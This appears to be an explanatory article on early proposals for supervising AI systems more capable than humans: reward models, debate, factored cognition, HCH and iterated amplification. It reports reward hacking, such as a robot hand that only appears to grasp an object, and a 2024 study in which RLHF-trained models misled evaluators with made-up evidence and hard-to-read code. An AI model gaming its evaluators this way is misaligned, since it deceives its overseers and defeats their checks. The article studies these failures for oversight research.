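# Early proposals for supervising AI systems smarter than humans, and how their assumptions have held up

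## Training AI on human judgment, and where that stops working

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to keep supervision reliable when an AI system is more capable than its supervisor. It is part of AI alignment, the branch of AI research that tries to make systems act as their developers and users intend. People's judgments of a modern language model's outputs shape much of its behavior, so training does not correct mistakes that people cannot see, and may even reward them. In 2017 and 2018, researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) and Ought (a small research nonprofit) proposed several ways to extend ordinary training on human judgment to systems more capable than their supervisors.

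### Where a training signal comes from

Machine learning needs a training signal, a measure of how well the system did, which the training algorithm uses to adjust the system. The easiest signal to produce is an automatic check. A program can check who won a game of Go, or whether a list of numbers is in order, as many millions of times as training requires. Where nobody can write such a program, a person can demonstrate the task, for instance by labeling images or steering a robot by remote control, and the system learns to imitate them. Or the person can let the system do the task and judge the result.

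Human judgments can be used to train AI on more tasks than demonstrations can, because people can recognize many things that they cannot do. Anyone can tell whether a simulated one-legged robot has done a backflip or fallen over, even though hardly anyone could steer its joints through the flip. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) explicitly assumes that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. But in reinforcement learning, a system tries things out and learns to repeat whatever earned it a reward, which can take thousands of hours of experience, far more than a person could watch and score.

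### Reward models and the simulated backflip

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) reduced the number of human judgments needed by adding a second neural network, called a reward model. They trained it on a modest number of human judgments to predict which behavior a person would prefer, then used its predictions as the reward for behavior that people hadn't judged. This method is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

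Three processes run at the same time. The agent (the system in training) acts in its environment and adjusts its behavior to raise the reward that the reward model predicts. The software selects pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behavior and shows them to a person, who marks one clip as better, calls them equal or declines to compare them. The software also updates the reward model to fit all the comparisons collected so far, and the agent continues training with the updated model.

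The link between a comparison and a reward is a short formula. The reward model assigns a number to each moment of a clip. Write $R_1$ and $R_2$ for the totals over the two clips. The predicted chance that the person prefers clip 1 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

If clip 1 totals 2 and clip 2 totals 1, the formula gives clip 1 a 73% chance of being chosen. Chess ratings work similarly, using the difference between two players' ratings to predict how often one beats the other. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The researchers also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, since people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is plainly better.

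The team first tested this on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari video games, all of which already had a score. They hid the score from the agent and used it only to measure the outcome. On the robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons brought the agent close to what ordinary reinforcement learning achieved with the true score. Results on the Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were mixed. In the driving game Enduro, human feedback did better than a standard algorithm with access to the score, because people rewarded any progress toward passing a car. In Qbert, the agent never got beyond the first level.

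OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a task with no score, from about 900 human comparisons. These took less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. OpenAI staff also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the backflip by hand, which produced a clumsier flip. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in human labor at the US minimum wage. They concluded that reducing the amount of feedback further would bring little benefit, at least in settings like these.

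### Reward hacking

A system trained for reward will learn whatever behavior earns reward during training. Reward hacking means gaining reward by exploiting errors in the judge (whoever's verdict counts as the supervision) or the reward model instead of doing the task well. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrated this with an imaginary cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it may close its eyes. If it is rewarded for using up cleaning supplies, as a measure of how much it cleans, it may pour bleach down the drain.

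The 2017 experiments supplied two real cases. In the first, an agent learning to play Pong sometimes learned to bat the ball back and forth forever, neither losing points nor scoring them, when the researchers stopped collecting human comparisons of its behavior early in training. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) traced such behavior to the reward model, which overestimated the reward in situations where it had received no feedback. No one had approved of the endless rally, and anyone who saw it would have marked it down, so the remedy was to keep asking people for comparisons as the agent's behavior changed.

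In the other case, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The reward model had predicted human approval correctly, but the human was wrong. More comparisons from the same camera would have made the problem worse. OpenAI fixed it by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let the evaluators judge depth. The fix was a good one, but it depended on someone noticing the trick and knowing what the evaluators had failed to see.

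### Two meanings of scalable oversight

Amodei and colleagues used the phrase "scalable oversight" in 2016 for the problem of supervising an AI system when human time is limited. In their example, the best way to judge an office-cleaning robot might be to ask how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody can spend that long on each training example, so developers rely on quicker questions, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. The paper assumes that the supervisor is competent to judge the work and lacks only time. It therefore suggests letting the agent see its true reward on a small fraction of its attempts and having it learn which easy-to-check signals predict that reward.

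Six years later, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) defined scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. The term is now used in this sense. This problem is harder than a shortage of supervision, since a supervisor who lacks the skill to see what is wrong may gain little from more time. Reward models greatly eased that shortage, but they don't by themselves make up for a supervisor's lack of skill, because a reward model trained on someone's judgments inherits that person's blind spots.

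*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a class of tasks "beyond human scale", which a single person can neither perform nor understand well enough to judge. Its examples include designing a transit system, making economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. Developers could wait for results, for instance by watching economic growth for several years, but a system that gets feedback only once every few years will learn very slowly. In practice, developers use a quick measure that usually goes along with what they want. The paper's example is users' reported satisfaction, used as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. A system trained hard enough to raise that number may do best by keeping up fraudulent appearances or by manipulating users into giving high ratings.

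### When training teaches a model to convince

For some years, this worry rested on the robot hand anecdote and a prediction that AI systems would manipulate human ratings. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested it on language models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using a fairly standard training setup. They compared each model before and after RLHF on tasks with known correct answers, which they withheld from the evaluators.

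One task was reading comprehension. A model saw a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, also saw the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The researchers ran this task with two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments like these and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare chatbots. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run the program and write tests for it.

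After RLHF, people approved of the models' outputs more often, but the share of correct outputs barely rose. The last column below gives the share of wrong outputs that people accepted, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward used in training | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
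| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance when there are only two answers to choose from. Reduced effort doesn't explain it, since readers used their full three minutes in both conditions and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs. RLHF changed the kind of mistakes the model made. Before RLHF, the model often contradicted itself or cited something irrelevant when arguing for a wrong answer. Afterwards, its arguments were more coherent, and people believed the evidence it made up, such as statistics. Its wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions, yet passed every test the evaluators thought to write. In one case, the trained model's program fooled people even though it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's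 own tests, while the earlier model's program passed 58.3% and did not fool them.

The programming result partly follows from the experiment's design. Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available, having noticed that their evaluators mostly wrote simple tests. A model trained to pass simple tests will naturally get past people who write them. This objection doesn't apply to the reading results, where the reward came from human preferences. In a control run that trained models on correctness itself, the models did improve, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This points to the flawed reward signal as the cause, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

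The larger reservation is that the evaluators were at a disadvantage because of the three-minute limit. The models had about seven billion parameters, very small by the standards of 2026, and were no match for a careful adult with an hour to spare. So the study measured a shortage of supervision in the 2016 sense, and it applies only by analogy to supervisors who are truly outmatched. The analogy is still worth taking seriously, because commercial feedback often comes from people who spend about a minute on each judgment.

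### 722 manuscripts

Mathematics offers a case in which no experimenter chose the task or the time limit. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting solutions to, or progress on, 372 open problems. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate very roughly that the computing cost of each result was between $100 and $1,000. A specialist can take weeks to referee a single research paper.

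About 45% of the papers came with some code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the language. For a proof in Lean, both the training signal and the quality control can be automatic. Readers had to check the other papers, roughly 400, themselves. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error, which invalidated the argument of one paper and a construction that two others relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had Lean code. By October 10 another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal for frontier mathematics. These numbers are small for such a large release, but they leave out the errors nobody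 has found, which are the main difficulty.

Lean leaves people less to check, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper. Xena gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but allows the variables to be zero, which makes it trivially false. Lean accepts it as a statement, though it would reject any proof of it. Of the 290 theorems released with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One such paper offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code checks only a corollary, so people have to check the proof of the full conjecture themselves. An expert can usually spot such a mismatch quickly, but it takes longer when the statement depends on thousands of lines of new definitions, as it does in the computer-checked classification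 of finite simple groups.

And mathematics is the friendly case. There is no Lean for a transit system.

### Testing a method before anyone needs it

If no one can tell whether an AI system's answers are right, researchers cannot tell whether a method of supervising it worked. Experiments on scalable oversight therefore create this situation artificially, using questions whose answers the experimenters know but withhold until scoring.

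One way to test human supervision of a more capable AI is to hide information from the judge. For example, the AI may see a whole story while the judge sees only the question and the passages the AI chooses to quote. This is easy to run and gives a clean comparison, but the judge lacks only facts and may be able to follow any argument about them. A judge supervising a superhuman AI engineer would also lack the understanding needed to follow some of its arguments.

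Sandwiching comes closer to that situation. The experimenter picks a task on which the model knows more than the judges but less than experts, hence the name. The judges supervise the model as best they can, and the experts score the result. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) credits the idea to Ajeya Cotra, who set it out in 2021. When Bowman and colleagues tried it, people who could chat with an unreliable language model did substantially better than the model alone and better than people working unaided. That was encouraging, but an assistant that merely makes mistakes is a milder test than one that was rewarded in training for winning approval.

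The third option replaces the human judge with a weaker language model. These experiments are quick to repeat, and the experimenter can choose different models to vary the gap in ability between the judge and the model it judges. However, they don't show whether people fail on the same tasks as weaker models.

To compare results across such experiments, researchers often report the performance gap recovered, a measure that Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023:

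$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{score with the method} - \text{weak baseline}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak baseline}}$$

The weak baseline is the score that weak supervision starts from, and the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on ground truth. If the baseline is 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the method reaches 80%, the method has recovered 20 of 30 points, or about 67% of the gap. A value of zero means the method added nothing, and a negative value means it did harm. Because the measure is a ratio, it becomes unstable when the baseline and ceiling are close, and a high value can still leave many wrong answers if the ceiling is low.

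None of these tests existed in their present form when the main proposals appeared. In order, with the work on reward models that preceded them, these were:

- June 2017: learning a reward model from human comparisons, by Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind.
- May 2018: debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei at OpenAI.
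- May 2018: factored cognition, which splits a hard problem into small pieces for people who each see only a little of the whole, by Andreas Stuhlmüller and colleagues at Ought.
- October 2018: iterated amplification, which builds a training signal for hard questions out of answers to easier ones, by Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei at OpenAI.
- November 2018: recursive reward modeling, in which models trained on easier tasks help people evaluate a model trained on a harder one, by Leike and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind.

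## Dividing a hard question among many people

Factored cognition and iterated amplification both rest on the older idea that people with little time and limited knowledge can together answer a question none of them could answer alone. Paul Christiano came to this idea through a problem with human approval, and had worked out much of it in blog posts by 2016.

### Humans consulting HCH

Christiano imagined an AI assistant, Arthur, that always takes the action it expects a person, Hugh, to rate most highly after thinking it over at length. This design is appealing because Arthur needs no goal of its own that could set it against Hugh. However, Arthur acts only on ideas that look good to both of them, so it won't play a chess move too deep for Hugh to appreciate. Getting more out of Arthur therefore requires making Hugh a better judge.

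In January 2016 Christiano described the best judge he could define. A person named Hugh receives a question, along with a machine that answers other questions exactly as he would if he had the same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, without end. Christiano called this HCH, for "humans consulting HCH".

Write $H(Q, M)$ for the answer Hugh gives to question $Q$ when he can consult machine $M$. The definition is then

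$$\text{HCH}(Q) = H(Q, \text{HCH})$$

Because HCH appears on both sides of its definition, finite versions are an easier place to start. $\text{HCH}_0$ is Hugh working alone, and $\text{HCH}_{n+1}(Q) = H(Q, \text{HCH}_n)$ is Hugh with access to the version one level down. HCH is the limit of these versions as $n$ grows, if their answers settle.

Suppose the question is whether a city should extend a tram line to its airport, and each copy of Hugh has fifteen minutes. With invented figures, two levels of the tree might look like this:

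- Should the city extend the tram to the airport?
  - How many trips a year would people make on the extension? *800,000*
    - How many passengers use the airport each year? *4 million*
    - What share of passengers take rail at similar airports? *20%*
  - What would the extension cost per year? *$24 million*
    - What would construction cost, spread over 30 years? *$20 million a year*
    - What would it cost to run? *$4 million a year*
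  - What does the existing airport bus cost per trip? *$8*

At the top, Hugh divides $24 million by 800,000 and finds that each tram trip would cost $30, nearly four times as much as the bus. The copy who looks up rail's share at other airports needn't know that anyone is considering a tram. But Hugh forgot the people who live along the route, and good work from the copies below him can't make up for a question he never asked. A careful Hugh would use another question to ask what he had left out.

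If everyone in such a tree asks ten questions and the tree goes six levels below the top, it contains 1,111,111 people. If each spends fifteen minutes, together they do about 139 working years of thinking, though no one sees more than a small part of the problem.

Christiano meant HCH as a definition rather than a plan to hire people. It specified precisely what a person would conclude with almost unlimited time and help, and it gave a standard for judging real systems. Any version developers could build would replace the perfect copies of Hugh with a model's predictions of what he would say, and it could be no more capable than that model. In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, Zhu (2018) stresses that no system trained by iterated amplification ever thinks like HCH. The closest resemblance comes during training, when copies of the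 current model divide up a task.

### Can small pieces add up to a hard thought?

The standard is useful only if HCH would be wise, which depends on a claim about how thinking works. In Zhu's strong version, all difficult and creative insights come from chains of smaller, easier ones. Suppose a genius who knows only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years, and that people make progress 100 times more slowly with each step down in cleverness. A merely bright person, three steps below the genius, could then prove the theorem in 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 years, or two billion.

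A skeptic would deny that a finite amount of extra time can always make up for less ability. The argument is also about one person whose memory spans two billion years. HCH replaces that person with many people who each start fresh and leave within minutes, and it is a separate question whether they can do what the one person could.

In one sense, small steps are certainly enough. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, built a question-answering program that records how a person breaks up a question and reuses the method. Ought (2018) reported that after a person worked through two small expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language, the program could evaluate every other expression without help. Any computation can be written as such an expression, so a tree of workers following simple rules can do whatever a computer can.

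That isn't much comfort, because workers who only follow rules could run a dangerous program as faithfully as a safe one, without using their own judgment. Zhu lists as one of the main open problems in Christiano's approach whether people can split up every task they care about without in effect building an AI "out of human transistors". Supervision therefore depends on a narrower premise, that people can divide hard thinking into pieces that each worker understands well enough to judge, at a reasonable cost.

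### Ninety seconds at a time

Ought set out to test this on people. In July 2018 it had two prototypes of software for building trees of questions but had tried them only informally, with one user at a time (Ought 2018). Over the following months it ran seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organizations. In all but one session, participants answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Each participant opened a workspace containing one question or subquestion, usually had 90 seconds to answer it or break it up, and then moved to another.

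Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours when divided among a group, roughly twelve times as long. The groups therefore finished only a few. The 90-second limit also made participants frantic, and Ought came to prefer limiting text instead, for instance to 400 characters in and out of each workspace. It also added "oracles", participants with full background information who answered the subquestions that were clearly possible to split, so that the others could work on the less clear ones. Ought tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard, and that the sessions had probably not yet reached the hard part.

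That autumn Ben Goldhaber ran a second experiment for Ought, this time without trees. Programmers took turns at puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that require both an insight and a working program. Each had ten minutes with a shared notes file and code editor before someone new took over. In 281 turns, about 47 hours of work, they solved 4 of 40 problems.

That result is weaker evidence against dividing up the work than it appears. The average problem got seven turns, or 70 minutes, while the organizers estimated that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes. Fifteen of the problems got fewer than five turns. Some players could not have solved the problems alone either, and the experiment had no comparison group of people working alone.

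One of Ought's chains ran to 41 players and still failed, probably because of a one-line bug that nobody could find in a ten-minute turn. On other problems, players spent their whole turn reading what earlier players had tried. Players made progress more easily when someone had left them a task they could do without understanding the rest of the problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Ought found that most players needed several attempts to learn to make small contributions and set up the next person's work, instead of getting as far as they could themselves.

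### Judging experts instead of doing the work

In March 2019 Ought stopped asking participants to produce answers and had them judge answers instead. *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. Checking an answer can be easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. If an expert or a trained model can already answer a question, and people can check the answer, there is little point in rebuilding it from tiny pieces. And breaking up any interesting task had turned out to need extremely large trees of subtasks. The change also suited machine learning, because a model that can't imitate a demonstration perfectly needs some measure of which of its attempts are better.

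The new experiments were a game in which a judge had to decide what a reviewer for the music magazine Pitchfork thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, too few for the whole review. Two experts who had read it each proposed an answer. One was honest and the other was trying to trick the judge. The experts could lie about anything except what the review said and where it said it. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each question got two rival answers, and a new judge chose between them under the same rules. This continued until a judge chose an answer without asking any questions.

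If every judge used all six questions, a tree three levels deep would need 259 judges. One real tree ran for more than two months without answering the top-level question. It involved 42 subquestions and 195 assignments shared among 22 people. To make games finish, the team had the two experts agree to contest one branch and concede the rest.

Ought had hoped that players who wanted to win would discover good ways of questioning the experts. They invented some tricks, but most suited only the rules of this game and the habits of Pitchfork reviewers, so Ought's staff decided to devise strategies themselves. After several months, Ought had not shown that judges could reliably pick the honest answer.

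### Forty-nine arguments about films

The next experiment dropped the back-and-forth. An expert read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations (Ought, 2020). Whether or not the claim was true, the expert then built the best short argument for it from a few subclaims with supporting quotes. A different expert added quotes meant to undermine each step.

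Without seeing the review, each judge saw a single step of an argument, such as one subclaim with its quotes, and estimated how likely it was to be true. At least four people judged every step, and an argument passed only if all its steps did. Ought collected 2,722 judgments on 49 arguments in three versions. The longest version had about four steps on average.

| What the judges could see | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
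|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotes, one step at a time | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

(The first two rows include two arguments that Ought left out of its main analysis.)

Checking one step at a time caught most false claims but also rejected more than half of the true ones. The accuracy figures are also inflated, because Ought chose the cutoffs for each row after seeing the data, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true. People who saw only the claim were guessing, so tuning alone can produce the 55% in the first row. With a less favorable pair of cutoffs, accuracy on the longest arguments also fell to 55%. The gap between the second and third rows is too small to show that the extra level of argument helped, and some judges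 in the third row had more text to read.

Much of this fragility arose because people who looked at the same step and the same evidence gave widely different estimates. On average, they also leaned toward believing a claim even when it was false. For the longest arguments, the best setting came close to letting the most suspicious judge veto a step.

Combining several people's answers by vote can correct the errors that differ from one person to the next. A judge who is right about each step 80% of the time will accept a sound five-step argument only 33% of the time, but nine such judges, voting independently on each step, will accept it 91% of the time. In this experiment, though, many judges made the same errors, which voting doesn't remove.

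Ought examined nine false claims that passed under one setting of the cutoffs. In eight of them, judges had failed to notice that a piece of evidence was missing. One argument was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread abroad despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was pleased to see it spread, but not that the politics were the reason. In fact, the reviewer cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert could reply only with quotes, which could not show that evidence was missing.

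In other cases the review contained the evidence, but it was too spread out to fit in the space allowed. One false claim described a film's characters as high-school activists, supported by quotes that called them "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults. One of them was a college graduate, but such clues were scattered through the review, and the opposing expert had only 200 characters to present them. True claims had the same problem. One paragraph made it clear that the reviewer liked a film, but no single sentence in it said so.

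Better rebuttals would fix the first kind of error, and Ought planned to allow them. The second kind bears more directly on the premise because it came from splitting up the text.

### Immersion, missing concepts and bureaucracy

Film reviews are short, and the facts needed for harder work may be much more widely scattered. One engineer with long experience on design teams argued that ten people can build something better than any of them could alone, but only because they constantly explain things to each other and develop overlapping understandings of the whole project. Sometimes the best fix for a problem with a laser is a different algorithm, and only someone who understands both will think of it. On this view, the project would fail if a hundred people, each spending a tenth of the time, replaced the ten.

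Christiano himself raised a related difficulty in 2016. In his example, workers who have never met calculus must write a very good textbook on general relativity, and each has only one day. That may be too short for any of them to learn the theory. The understanding would then have to be spread across many people, none of whom has it, but they would still have to write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly. He thought this sounded hard. Zhu's answer is a stronger form of HCH in which workers can also talk to each other directly and use a shared memory, so that knowledge builds up outside any one person's head, as in an ant colony. Zhu is unsure how this would work in detail. It also brings back the worry about human transistors, since the workers might not understand what the group as a whole knows.

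Christiano took such doubts seriously enough to offer $10,000, in *Prize for probable problems* (2018), for the best evidence that his approach was doomed.

In 2022, alignment researcher John Wentworth drew on experience of organizations to attack the premise, in what he called a one-sided rant. He wrote that HCH is an infinite bureaucracy, and that real bureaucracies get poor results even though most people in them are decent and trying to help. A business owner who knows no law and a lawyer who doesn't know the business will usually draft a worse contract than an owner who knows both, even though people could have made money for centuries by solving that problem. Wentworth also expected large trees to spread bad ideas. If a worker sends up a message that is catchy but wrong, others may pass it on, and in a vast tree the messages that reach the top will be the ones best at getting passed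 on.

Copies of one person would probably have less office politics than ordinary colleagues, because they want the same thing. Wei Dai, another contributor to the debate, pointed out that economists' explanations of why organizations waste effort depend heavily on conflicting interests. But even people who share a goal have to find out what each other's time and trouble are worth. The members of one shared house trusted one another completely, yet during the pandemic they spent hours each week negotiating rules about infection risk. They avoided most of this arguing once they began charging each other $1 for every one-in-a-million chance of catching covid.

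### What a larger tree would change

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher more hopeful about splitting problems, argued that real trees would differ from human organizations in two further ways. One is that if the same model does every worker's job, developers can work out an elaborate way of cooperating and teach it once, whereas a company has to train each employee. Wentworth accepted this point but replied that if so much depends on good protocols, people ought to be testing them on humans now.

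The other difference is size. If each worker can ask two questions, a hundred rounds of amplification would approximate a tree of $2^{100}$ workers, or about $10^{30}$, which is far larger than any human institution. Wentworth answered that organizations seem to get worse as they grow, and that someone needs to explain why the trend would reverse. His argument is stronger, because adding workers helps only when the question has been split well, and it can't recover a clue that was lost when the text was divided.

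Ought's experiments cannot settle the dispute. Before anyone had played the relay game, Shah predicted that players would need more than fifty times as long as he would alone to solve one of the harder puzzles, and might never solve it. Optimists and critics both expected difficulties, so the difficulties are only weak evidence for either side. The participants also had little practice, and the deepest arguments about films went only two levels down. The experiments do show that dividing up even easy reading tasks was slow, and that judges given small pieces of text often could not agree.

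A success would also have been limited evidence, because the judges lacked only access to the text. The tests did not cover the relativity textbook case, where the workers lack the concepts.

Ought had hoped to show that accuracy rises as the trees get deeper, to reach five levels, and eventually to evaluate claims about whole collections of books. Instead, it stopped the experiments at the end of 2019 and built Elicit, software meant to take over parts of a forecaster's reasoning.

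## Iterated amplification as a training procedure

Ought's volunteers needed at least an hour or two to split up a single reading question, so nobody could assemble a tree of a million people each time an AI system had to answer a question. Iterated amplification avoids building the tree by having a person split a question only once. The model in training answers the pieces, and the person combines the results. The model then learns to produce the combined answer by itself, which makes it a more useful assistant for the next, harder question. In October 2018, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI published a working version that they had tested on five small problems about numbers and networks.

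### One person and several copies of a model

The researchers write $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$ for the person, H, and the model, X, working together. H receives a question $Q$ and asks X a subquestion $Q_1$. After reading the answer $A_1$, H asks another, and after a fixed number of subquestions H gives a final answer $A$. Each subquestion goes to a separate copy of X.

This step is the amplification, because H with helpers can answer questions that H alone can't. Training X to reproduce $A$ directly from $Q$, without help, is the distillation, which turns a slow arrangement of many calls into a fast model that needs only one. Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, whose title is the method's other common name, reduces the procedure to a line that repeats:

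$$X \leftarrow \text{Distill}\big(\text{Amplify}^H(X)\big)$$

Cotra presents the method as a way around a trade-off. A system that imitates people stays within the range of known human behavior but can't do much better than they do. Rewarding a system for results can let it surpass people, but also makes it prone to reward hacking. In iterated amplification, X only imitates, but what it imitates keeps getting better.

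If H had to answer every training question in person, the cost would be hopeless. The 2018 procedure therefore adds a second model, H′, which learns to stand in for H. Four processes run at the same time:

1. H answers a sample of questions with X's help, and the software records every subquestion, every subanswer and the final answer.
2. H′ trains on these records to predict what H does, both which subquestion H asks next and what H concludes at the end.
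3. H′ takes H's place and, with copies of X, answers a much larger number of questions.
4. X trains on the resulting pairs of questions and answers.

H′ needs far fewer examples than X would, because it learns only how to split questions and combine answers. But it has to keep learning throughout training, since a person reacts differently to nonsense from an untrained X than to good answers from a trained one.

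At first X answers at random, so H ignores it and answers only the questions that are easy enough to do alone. X learns to copy those answers. H can then rely on X for easy pieces and answer slightly harder questions, which X learns in turn. X is therefore always learning to imitate a system a little better than itself, which improves whenever X does. Training on a moving target can be unstable, so the researchers had H′ consult an average of X's recent versions instead of the newest one.

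### Thirteen moves between eight seats

One of the five problems concerns permutations, which are rules for rearranging things. Imagine eight numbered seats and a rule that tells everyone where to move in each round:

| From seat | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To seat | 4 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

Write $\sigma(x)$ for the seat that a person in seat $x$ moves to, and $\sigma^k(x)$ for where that person sits after $k$ rounds. The question is where someone who starts in seat 1 ends up after 13 rounds, or $\sigma^{13}(1)$. H knows two rules for halving the number of rounds:

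$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)) \qquad\quad \sigma^{2k+1}(x) = \sigma(\sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)))$$

To find $\sigma^{13}(1)$, H splits the thirteen rounds into six, six and one. H asks X for $\sigma^6(1)$ and gets 4, then asks for $\sigma^6(4)$ and gets 7. The last round takes one look-up in the table, which gives the move from seat 7 to seat 2. X then trains on the result, $\sigma^{13}(1) = 2$.

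X can answer the question about six rounds because it was trained on such questions earlier. H then split six rounds into three and three, asking for $\sigma^3(1)$, which is 2, and then $\sigma^3(2)$, which is 4. Questions about three rounds came earlier still, and H answered them without X by looking up three moves in a row: 1 to 4, 4 to 7, 7 to 2. These look-ups always return the correct entry. Together with H's two rules, they are the only information about right answers used in training.

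Splitting the question all the way down into a full tree would take 13 look-ups, as many as following the person around the table by hand. The procedure saves work by using only the tree's top layer each time and having X supply the rest from what it has already learned.

After training, the developers discard the splitting procedure. X reads the table and the question and outputs 2 in one step. It may have found a method that doesn't involve halving. Christiano and colleagues consider this freedom important, because solving the pieces of an interesting problem separately is often much less efficient than considering the problem as a whole. The drawback for supervision is that the finished model need not use the splits that H approved.

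It is also uncertain whether a model can learn to skip the tree. Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019) point out in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* that a tree of calls can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and that in general no model can reproduce the result of such a tree in a single call. A small network can't learn to multiply large whole numbers in one pass, even when its trainers give it all the correct answers. The programs that mastered Go and chess approximate a vast tree of moves well enough to beat people, though not well enough to play perfectly. Iterated amplification needs approximations of that quality, and keeping errors small over many rounds is a separate problem.

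### What a board game provides

The Go programs use a closely related method. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) used a method they called expert iteration to train a program to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The "expert" is a slow search that simulates 10,000 games before each move. The "apprentice" is a neural network that learns to pick the expert's moves without searching. The search then uses the apprentice's predictions to decide which moves to examine first. This makes the search stronger, and the apprentice learns from the improved search.

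In their tests of one such step, the apprentice became about as strong as the search it had copied, winning 87 of 162 games against it. A search guided by the apprentice beat the unguided search in 97% of games. Guidance made the search take about twice as long, but the extra time explains little of the improvement, since an unguided search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of its games against the original.

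AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind announced the same year, works in much the same way, with 1,600 steps of search per move. It started from random play and, according to Google DeepMind (2017), won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a human champion. Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), published a day after the announcement, called the program a proof of concept for his approach. The network corresponds to X, and the search corresponds to H working with copies of X.

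Iterated amplification differs from game-playing programs in that no outside result corrects X. Every game of Hex or Go ends with a winner, even if both players move at random, and the results keep correcting the program's estimates of which moves are good. In iterated amplification, whether an answer is good depends entirely on how H splits questions and combines the answers. Christiano agreed, in a reply to a reader, that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than iterated amplification and more likely to be stable. That was part of his reason for running the 2018 experiments.

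Iterated amplification deliberately has no score to maximize, because a search that maximized some simple measure of real-world success would strongly encourage reward hacking. Christiano hoped that giving a well-intentioned system more time to think could make it more capable without changing what it is trying to do.

Suppose H must compare two designs for a city's transit system. Copies of X can estimate what each design would cost to build and which groups of riders it would serve badly. In iterated amplification, H makes the value judgments while combining these answers, such as how many late buses in a poor district would outweigh the savings from a cheaper tunnel, or how to weigh a cost today against one in thirty years. X is supposed to learn these judgments along with everything else, whereas a program that learns Go doesn't have to learn what counts as winning because the rules define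 it.

### Five toy problems

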